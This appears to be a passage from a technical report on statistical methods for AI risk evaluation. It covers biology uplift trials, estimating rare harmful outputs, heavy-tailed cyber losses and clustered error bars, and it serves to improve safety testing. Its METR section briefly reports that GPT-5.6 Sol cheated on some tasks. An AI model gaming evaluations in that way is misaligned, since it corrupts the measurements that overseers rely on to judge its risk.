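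The researchers had expected many more completions. They chose the size of the trial using pilot simulations, which suggested completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The team had registered a z-test, but there were too few completions for the normal approximation it relies on, so they switched to Fisher's exact test before finding out who had used AI.

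Fisher's test treats the total of nine completions as fixed and calculates the probability that random assignment alone would put at least four of them in the AI group. That probability is about 76%, so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped people finish the sequence.

The trial also provides little evidence that AI didn't help. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, and the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

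The trial can exclude a large absolute effect. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups shows that AI could have lowered the completion rate by up to 10 percentage points or raised it by up to 7, which excludes the 21.6-point rise the researchers had planned for. But the planned effect was 2.15 when expressed as a ratio, and the interval for the ratio includes that value.

A risk model multiplies its parameters, so the ratio matters more. In the invented example, a 30% increase in expected harm would be enough for the developer to restrict the model. A trial that can't exclude a doubling would leave that decision open.

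This also affects whether to buy such a trial. The invented menu listed the uplift trial with a log error of 0.6, but the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 implies about that much from sampling alone, before allowing for differences between a teaching exercise and a real attack. If those differences added an equally large error, the total would be about 0.86. The trial and the incident data would then be worth $22.1 million after costs, slightly less than the $22.4 million for the three cheaper measurements combined.

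#### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial, including pipetting and measuring RNA. Each task has its own difficulty and its own AI effect, but the model pulls the effects towards a shared average and accounts for differences in skill between participants. They estimate that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The interval for the core sequence has the same upper end by coincidence.

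The pooled estimate deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis, because the team chose this analysis after seeing that completions were rare. Alternative versions of the model gave similar overall estimates, which lends it some support. But five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies across tasks, so an estimate for a new task relies heavily on the model's assumptions.

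The 1.42 also applies only to a single task. If AI had that effect on each of three stages and an attacker had to complete them all, overall success would be 2.9 times as likely under the AND rule. An evaluator who used 1.42 as the uplift for a whole attack would underestimate the risk that the pooled model implies.

### Measuring steps instead of one endpoint

Most participants in the trial never finished the sequence, but some got much further than others. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed every step except the last one in DNA assembly. They estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.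 The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

The result on the 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without completing the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. Participants could also choose which tasks to work on, and had to grow cells before trying to produce a virus.

Progress on an early step may not lead to success either. People with AI submitted their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Counting a submitted request as a completed step would have shown uplift that did little to help anyone finish.

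Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, make a more radical case for measuring steps. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 26% of the time.

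The pilot's daily results show more clearly where people got stuck. Nearly everyone completed the first day's work. On the second day, which involved growing the bacteria and switching on the gene, three of five succeeded with AI and one of four without it. Everyone who reached the third day succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't seek statistical power at all, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of how AI helps.

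They also want protocols that hardly anyone can complete without AI, to leave room for uplift. Successes are then rare in the comparison group, but a large effect can be easier to detect. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', five completions with AI would be significant if nobody finished without it, whereas 13 would be needed if five people did. An evaluator would still struggle to estimate the size of the effect, because the ratio of the two completion rates is undefined when the comparison rate is zero.

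Their most useful proposal is to divide a protocol into stages that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. Suppose a protocol has three stages, each with a 40% success rate, so that 6.4% of people would complete all three. If 76 people attempt the whole protocol, about five will finish, and the standard error will be 44% of the estimate. If all 76 attempt every stage and the evaluator multiplies the three rates, the standard error falls to 24%. Getting the same precision from attempts at the whole protocol would take more than three times as many people.

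Multiplying the stage success rates is correct only if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others, but skilled people tend to do well at several. In planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between growing cells and producing the virus. With that correlation, the expected completion rate without AI was 18.8%, whereas multiplying the three stage rates gives 13%. Evaluators can correct for this by recording each person's results across stages and estimating the correlation.

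Evaluators still need statistics, because a risk model requires an estimate of how much p changes, and observations can't provide one without some measure of error. A study divided into segments can provide both the observations and an estimate with its error, and it often costs little more than a trial with a single endpoint.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

An evaluator testing a model's answers to single questions can also estimate rates well below what she could observe directly. Evaluators usually assume that repeated answers to a question are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates failure rates under this assumption but warns that the error bars may be too narrow if the answers are correlated.

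Sampling a model repeatedly can reveal harmful behavior that a single answer per request misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per request.

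#### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, which is that developers test hundreds of queries but users send billions. For each query, the paper estimates an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test query produced the behaviour, some will have higher probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest probabilities can help predict what a larger set of queries would contain.

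The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters after release, such as one query in 100,000.

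The straight line is based on extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes. The line is correct if the scores follow the Gumbel shape, because −ln p then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step, the most dangerous query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore reveal a serious risk even if it produced no harmful answers.

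Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of a particular piece of text as a stand-in for a harmful answer, because they could calculate it without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

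The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The line depends on just ten points, so a few unusual queries can change its slope. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluator, but attackers have good reason to send different ones. These forecasts are better suited to deciding where to test further than to supporting a claim that a model is safe.

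#### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Instead of extrapolating across queries, Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one query. They use importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that produces the harmful outcome more often and then corrects for the difference. If P(x) is the probability of answer x under the model being tested, Q(x) is its probability under the second model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

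(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and the second model gives them half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely under the second model, 500 answers from that model would include about 250 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

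In their tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The estimate is unbiased as long as the second model can produce every answer that the original can. But if the second model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, most estimates will be too low, and a few will be far too high.

They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query. By the rule of three, 10,000 samples without a harmful answer show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so this check can't confirm much lower estimates. The method also requires the probability of each answer under both models, which outside evaluators often can't get. It would probably work poorly for long agent runs, because the weights multiply across tokens and could vary enormously.

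Even an accurate estimate for one query may not carry over to similar ones. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore sample many wordings before trying to estimate the probability precisely for any one of them.

#### Dividing a rare event into likelier ones

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. The evaluator sets intermediate levels, estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies the results. An event with a probability of one in a million might have six levels, each with a 10% chance of being reached from the one before. With 1,000 independent trials at each level, or 6,000 in total, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary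 sampling would need over 18 million trials for the same precision.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They estimate the probability that a random input makes the model choose a particular next token, when that probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method starts from a fitted approximation of how the activations vary, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

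An evaluator could try the same idea on a simulated network attack by saving the state whenever the agent completes a stage and starting several new runs from there. This resembles Romero-Severson and colleagues' segments, except that each run starts from a position the agent has reached. Starting from only a few saved states would make the later runs less independent, so she would need to save a variety of them.

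#### Scoring the estimates

Evaluators also need a way to compare these methods, and the usual measures of error work badly for very small probabilities. Squared error barely distinguishes an estimate of one in a million from an estimate of zero. Error on a logarithmic scale does, but it becomes infinite when the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

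∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss when p is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When α is 1.5, the two errors are about equally bad. When α is 2, the loss for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the loss for one ten times too high, if ε is negligible.

The choice of α can change which method performs best. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, their splitting method beat its strongest rival on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate. These models are all tiny compared with those tested for dangerous capabilities, so the ranking may not carry over.

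An evaluator should therefore choose the penalty before comparing methods, based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Parulekar and Liu's loss also penalises errors that wouldn't change a release decision, so a method that scores well on it may still be a poor use of the budget.

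## Heavy-tailed harm and skewed estimates

One successful attack might cost a small company $2 million, while another shuts down hospitals across a country. Damage from attacks may well be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values contribute much of its mean or variance.

In the worked example, the expected yearly harm R has a lognormal distribution. It is skewed, with a mean nearly four times its median, but its mean and variance are both finite. Some other distributions have an infinite variance, or even an infinite mean, and then more data help much less than an evaluator would expect.

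### Tail exponents

The simplest heavy-tailed model is a power law. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent α describes how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.2, losses ten times larger are about 16 times rarer. Each tenfold range of losses, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, therefore adds 10/16, or about 63%, as much to the mean as the range below it. These additions shrink, so the mean is finite. The variance depends on squared losses, so each range adds 100/16, or over six times, as much to it as the range below, and the variance is infinite. With an exponent of 1 or less, the additions to the mean don't shrink, so the mean is infinite too. A lognormal distribution has a finite mean and variance because its large values eventually become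 rare faster than under any power law.

An infinite variance changes how much an evaluator learns by averaging past losses. Among n losses, the expected number above x is n(m/x)^α. This equals one when x is m × n^(1/α), so the largest loss is typically about that size. When α is between 1 and 2, the error in the total grows at the same rate as the largest loss. Dividing by n gives the error in the average:

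typical error ∝ n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α))

For an exponent of 1.2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

| Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Finite | Finite | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | Finite | Infinite | 8 times |
| 1.2 | Finite | Infinite | 64 times |
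| 1.1 | Finite | Infinite | 2,048 times |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite | No amount is enough |

In the invented menu of measurements, incident data cost $0.5 million. If the price rose in proportion to the number of incidents, halving the error would cost $2 million under the usual rule and $32 million with a tail exponent of 1.2. With that exponent, the average of a large sample also falls below the true mean about five times in six, because most samples don't include a big enough disaster.

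### A straight line through a curved model

Even when the variance is finite, skew can make the delta method, a common shortcut, unreliable. The method approximates a formula by a straight line around the central estimate and treats the result as normally distributed. It is quick and works well when the uncertainties are small.

For the worked example, the evaluator starts at the medians, where R is $20 million. She approximates each parameter's standard deviation by its median times its log standard deviation, then multiplies by the effect of that parameter on R:

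- N has a standard deviation of 10 attempts, and each attempt adds $1 million, so it contributes $10 million.
- p has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each point adds $10 million, so it contributes $20 million.
- H has a standard deviation of $60 million, and each extra dollar of damage adds $0.40, so it contributes $24 million.

The square root of the sum of the squares gives a standard deviation of $32.8 million. The delta method's 95% interval is therefore $20 million ± 1.96 × $32.8 million, or −$44 million to $84 million. The correct lognormal interval is $0.8 million to $500 million. The delta interval's lower end is impossible, but its upper end is more dangerous, because R has a 19% chance of exceeding it instead of the intended 2.5%.

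The developer would restrict the model if it learned that R was above $100 million, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) depends only on how likely R is to exceed that figure and by how much. The delta method's bell curve puts less than 1% of the probability above $100 million, so it gives an EVPI of about $0.08 million instead of the correct $41 million. An evaluator who trusted this estimate would reject all four available measurements, because even the cheapest costs $0.2 million.

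Even with R's true mean of $77 million and true standard deviation of $284 million, a normal curve gives an EVPI of about $102 million, two and a half times the correct value. It puts 47% of the probability above $100 million, instead of the correct 16%, and offsets this with a 39% chance of negative harm. Applying the delta method at the parameters' means, with their true standard deviations, gives $59 million. The approximation can therefore make testing look worthless or much too valuable, depending on the point at which the evaluator linearizes the model.

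### METR's lopsided intervals

Estimates of what a model can do may also be skewed. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a good example because METR publishes the intervals. The table gives estimates that METR (2026) released in January. It also includes one for Claude Opus 4.6, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) took from METR's website, and two for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) published in June. The last two columns show the estimate divided by the lower end of the interval, and the upper end divided by the estimate.

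| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.3 | 3.5 |
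| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5.5 | 161 |

Some of the skew arises because METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length. If the estimate is 12 hours, an error of a factor of two makes it either 6 hours too low or 12 hours too high. GPT-4's interval is almost symmetrical on the logarithmic scale.

The rest arises because METR is running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so little evidence remained to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and attempts many times, and a resample that leaves out the hardest failures can produce an enormous horizon.

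A symmetrical error bar would mislead. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 61 hours wide, and centering that width on the 12-hour estimate gives −18 to 42 hours. Using the shorter, lower side for both sides gives 5 to 19 hours. If a developer had set a threshold at a 40-hour working week, the 5-to-19-hour bar would seem to rule out the model having reached it, though METR's interval does not.

The choice of method can matter as much as sampling. In March, METR (2026) described a test that treated Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating runs as successes would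 have put the horizon above 270 hours. METR does not consider any of its figures for that model robust.

METR's results also suggest spending on more long tasks rather than more runs of short ones. Between the two sets of estimates for Opus 4.5, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. More runs of the short tasks would have done little to lower it. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. By METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the tasks labelled longest are especially likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though the analysis is consistent with anything from no reduction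 to 60%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An evaluator who uses a time horizon in a risk model should include the estimate's whole skewed distribution, since the long upper tail may account for most of the expected harm.

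### What SaferAI's ranges leave out

Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate fat-tailed harm because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the mean of each factor, such as the mean damage per attack, and not how much individual attacks vary.

An accurate range for the mean would already account for disasters, because disasters raise the mean. But people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events by intuition, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their cyber report. They say damage per attack is the factor that needs the most care.

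Suppose that damage from individual attacks follows a power law with an exponent of 1.2 and a median of $50 million. The true mean is $168 million, and the worst 1% of attacks account for 46% of the total damage. An expert who pictured only the other 99% would put the mean at $91 million. With N and p as in the worked example, the expected yearly harm is $126 million using the true mean and $68 million using the expert's estimate. The developer ought to restrict the model, but would release it if relying on the expert's estimate.

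The PERT distributions that SaferAI fits to quantities add to the problem because they have a firm upper limit, which rules out average damage far worse than the experts imagined. Murray and colleagues list the lognormal as an alternative but left it out to keep the model simple.

#### Evidence on the tails of cyber losses

The evidence in SaferAI's report that cyber harm is heavy-tailed comes mainly from expert judgment. For ransomware against smaller companies, the human experts' distribution of total risk was so skewed that its mean lay above its 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues also found that the tail grew heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern.

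This is evidence of strong skew, but it doesn't establish infinite variance. In the worked example, R is lognormal, so its variance is finite, yet its mean of $77 million is above the middle half of its distribution, which runs from about $7 million to $60 million. The experts' distributions also mix uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about losses, so they can't be used to estimate a tail exponent for cyber losses.

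Records of actual losses would be better evidence, but they are incomplete where an evaluator most needs data. Some victims don't report attacks because they fear for their reputation. Murray and colleagues also note that ransom payments and other costs can change wildly from one year to the next, so the attacks in old records may differ from those a new model would affect.

We can learn little about the tail from ordinary losses. For example, a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.2 can have the same $50 million median as the power law above. One attack in ten exceeds $191 million under the power law and $233 million under the lognormal, so the lognormal looks slightly worse on this measure. But one attack in 10,000 exceeds $60 billion under the power law and only $4.3 billion under the lognormal. An expert's 80% range, or a few dozen incident reports, could easily fit both distributions.

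### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to work with logarithms. In the worked example, ln R is a sum, so a straight-line approximation introduces no error. The evaluator can report R as $20 million, multiplied or divided by 25. This gives the correct interval, which can't include negative harm.

But the developer still has to compare amounts in dollars, and the mean after converting back from the log scale depends heavily on the width of the distribution, as widening the range for p showed earlier. The log scale also can't represent a loss of zero, and choosing a lognormal assumes a finite mean without testing it.

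Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately. An analyst could fit one distribution to ordinary losses and a power law to losses above some threshold u. With n losses above the threshold, the usual estimate of the exponent is

α ≈ n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

The estimate of the tail exponent α has a standard error of about α/√n, where n is the number of losses used, so four times as much data halves the error. This holds even if the losses have infinite variance, because the estimator averages their logarithms, which keeps one giant loss from dominating the estimate.

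A precise estimate of the exponent doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of the mean. Suppose every loss in the invented example follows the power law and the evaluator has 400 of them. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 1.08 to 1.32, but the mean damage could be anywhere from $116 million to $369 million. The expected yearly harm would then lie between $87 million and $275 million, so the developer still couldn't be sure which option was better. If only the worst tenth of losses followed the power law, the evaluator would need about 4,000 incidents to get 400 that did. It would be better to pay for a complete record of large losses than for additional records of routine ones. The evaluator would also have to assume that the pattern continues beyond the largest loss on record, much as the extreme-value forecasts of rare model behaviour assume that their line continues.

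#### Exceedance probabilities

An evaluator can avoid using the mean by reporting an exceedance probability, the chance that harm will be greater than a given amount. This always lies between 0 and 1, however heavy the tail. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision makers may prefer it to an expected value. The US aviation regulator has a similar rule, which requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

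The evaluator has to specify whether she means expected harm or actual loss. SaferAI's simulation gives the chance that the *expected* yearly harm exceeds an amount, which can be very different from the chance of losing that much in a year. If N and p were known to equal their medians and every successful attack cost exactly $50 million, the expected harm would have no chance of exceeding $40 million, but losses would reach at least $50 million in about one year in three. Estimating the chance of an actual loss requires a second level of simulation that draws the attacks and their damage for each set of parameters. SaferAI lists this as a possible extension.

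Exceedance probabilities also don't measure how far a loss goes past the threshold. Two models that each have a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage look equally risky, even if losses above that threshold would typically be $2 billion for one and $200 billion for the other. Reporting probabilities for several thresholds helps, but the estimates become less reliable as the thresholds rise. In the comparison above, a single loss over $1 billion is about twice as likely under the power law as under the lognormal, and a loss over $50 billion is about 30,000 times as likely.

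A study is also hard to value when the decision follows a rule such as "restrict if the chance of a $1 billion attack exceeds 1% a year". The evaluator can calculate how often the study would change the decision, but to value that change she also has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be.

#### Capped losses

A cap counts any loss above a fixed amount as equal to that amount, which makes every average finite. Some caps reflect real limits, since a company can't lose more than it owns and an insurer's policy may limit what it pays. These caps are right for the company's or insurer's own decision, but the public bears any loss above them. The public's losses also have a limit, because no attack can destroy more than exists. That limit is far above any loss in the data, though, so the analyst's choice of cap can determine the result.

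### Value of information with unbounded harm

Suppose damage from individual attacks follows a power law with an exponent of 0.8 and a median of $50 million. Without a cap on damage, the mean is infinite. The table shows the value of learning p exactly under different caps, calculated with a known exponent and the same formula for the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) as before. Restricting the model still costs $100 million.

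| Cap on damage per attack | Average damage | Expected yearly harm | Best option now | Value of learning p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100M | $59M | $44M | Release | $7M |
| $500M | $114M | $85M | Release | $28M |
| $1B | $143M | $107M | Restrict | $36M |
| $10B | $277M | $207M | Restrict | $18M |
| $100B | $488M | $364M | Restrict | $8M |
| $1 trillion | $822M | $614M | Restrict | $3M |

The evaluator's beliefs about p and about the frequency of attacks of each size up to the cap are the same in every row, but the best option changes with the cap, and the value of learning p rises and then falls as the cap increases. The $2 million uplift trial, which measures p imperfectly, would be worth $4.4 million with a cap of $100 billion but only $1.2 million with a cap of $1 trillion. An evaluator who has to use an arbitrary cap should therefore repeat the calculation with several, as Iskandar does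 with disputed priors. If a study is worth its price under all of them, the decision to fund it doesn't depend on which one is used.

With no cap, the expected harm from release is infinite for every value of p above zero. The developer would restrict the model whatever it learned about p, so the EVPPI of p is zero, even though p is just as uncertain.

This depends on restriction removing the harm completely. If a safeguard only halved the harm, the expected loss would be infinite under both options, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Comparing the options within each simulated case instead gives an infinite expected saving, so the safeguard would seem to be worth any finite price. That is hard to use as advice, because the same is true of a safeguard that removes a thousandth of the harm. If two safeguards each protected against a different infinite expected loss, the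 calculation couldn't rank them.

Learning about the tail can be valuable even when learning p is not. Suppose there is a 90% chance that damage is as in the original worked example, which makes the expected harm $77 million, and a 10% chance that mean damage is infinite. The overall mean is then infinite, so the developer restricts the model. If a perfect study could show which case was true, there would be a 90% chance that the developer would release the model and save about $23 million, so the study would be worth about $21 million.

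After any real study, however much data it collected, some small probability would remain that the mean is infinite. That would keep the expected harm infinite and the developer's choice unchanged, so by this calculation even an excellent study of the tail has no value. An evaluator who rejects this conclusion has to accept a cap, a limit on the probability of catastrophe, or some other rule that gives less weight to extremely unlikely losses, and should state that rule before calculating what to buy.

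A simulation may not reveal the problem, because the average of any finite number of simulated losses is finite. With an exponent of 0.8, that average tends to double each time the number of draws increases 16-fold. Evaluators should rerun the simulation with many more draws and check how much of the total comes from the few largest. If the average keeps rising, or one draw supplies most of it, the EVPPI computed from those draws depends mainly on how many draws were run.

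## Dependent outcomes and shared sources of error

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had built her 50 break-in tasks on ten simulated company networks, with five tasks on each. An agent that can't get past one network's firewall will probably fail all five tasks there, so she would learn little from the last four failures. The formulas used so far treat the five results as independent, which would make her error bars too narrow. She would make a similar mistake if she assumed independence when her runs affected each other, her experts shared an assumption, or one benchmark informed several parameters of the risk model.

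### Tasks with a common source

Tasks share a source if they come from the same template, code repository, reading passage or simulated environment. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between sources. It is 1 if tasks from the same source always give the same result, and 0 if their results are no more alike than those of tasks from different sources.

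For m tasks from one source, each with variance σ², the variance of the average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by m²:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The expression 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate. With five tasks per network and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 50 tasks are only as informative as 23 independent ones. The standard error of the agent's score rises from 0.046 to 0.069, and the 95% interval widens from 0.51–0.69 to 0.47–0.73, which now includes the developer's 50% threshold.

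Adding more tasks on the same networks would hardly help. Ten tasks on each of the ten networks would be worth 27 independent tasks, whereas five tasks on each of 20 networks would be worth 45. But networks are expensive to build. If a new source costs A dollars and each task on it costs b dollars, including its runs, the best number of tasks per source is

m = √(((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (A/b))

This has the same form as the earlier rule for runs per task. If a network costs $9,000 and a task with six runs costs $2,400, about three tasks per network is best, and two to five is nearly as good.

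Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard correction for this problem from the social sciences to language-model evaluations. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of questions from the same source:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions that share a source. If a model tends to do well on both questions in a pair or badly on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises above SE₀. If the results within each source are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

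Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM, maths in several languages | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H, reading | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 |

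DROP's 9,622 questions therefore provided only about as much information as 1,030 independent questions would. The design effect differs so much between the two reading tests that an evaluator can't safely assume a typical value.

Repeated runs on one task are also dependent, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were separate questions. In the invented example, ten runs on each of ten tasks have a design effect of 4, which is why their standard error was twice that of 100 runs on different tasks.

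Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks and each score has a standard error of 0.069. If the errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 0.097. But an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and if this gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.069. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one should therefore give both the same tasks.

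### Estimating the overlap in advance

An evaluator has to choose sources before she has results from which to calculate ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests whether a pilot or earlier results could predict the loss of precision.

One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each problem has many versions built from one template. Qiu had a small maths model attempt each version 64 times, then simulated 1,000 evaluations for each of four ways of choosing 100 problems. The cluster bootstrap in the last column calculates an interval by repeatedly resampling whole templates.

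| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every case, even though the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, the intervals contained the true score about half the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the design-effect formula, 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 independent problems.

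Qiu estimated ρ from 15 of the original maths questions and used the other 85 to check the predictions. The median prediction was that cutting the number of templates from 100 to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52. Predictions from individual pilots were less reliable, with errors from −13% to +16% across the designs.

The simple design effect gives a multiplier of only 2.77, because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Qiu's pool was small. At one difficulty level, the 100-template design used 40 of the 85 available templates, and samples that take a large share of a pool vary less. Qiu therefore multiplied the variance between templates by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of templates used and T is the number available. Evaluators with only a dozen simulated networks would need the same correction to predict the score on that fixed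 set, but not if the networks represented the far larger number that attackers might target.

#### Planning from other systems' results

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, and its public results make a pilot unnecessary. Qiu used ten randomly chosen submissions to predict the median loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. Three submissions were almost enough to reach the same accuracy.

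The loss was much smaller than on GSM-Symbolic, because the correlation between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random, which is equivalent to losing 14 of the 40 tasks. Choosing five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly better than choosing at random, because it covered most of the eligible repositories every time.

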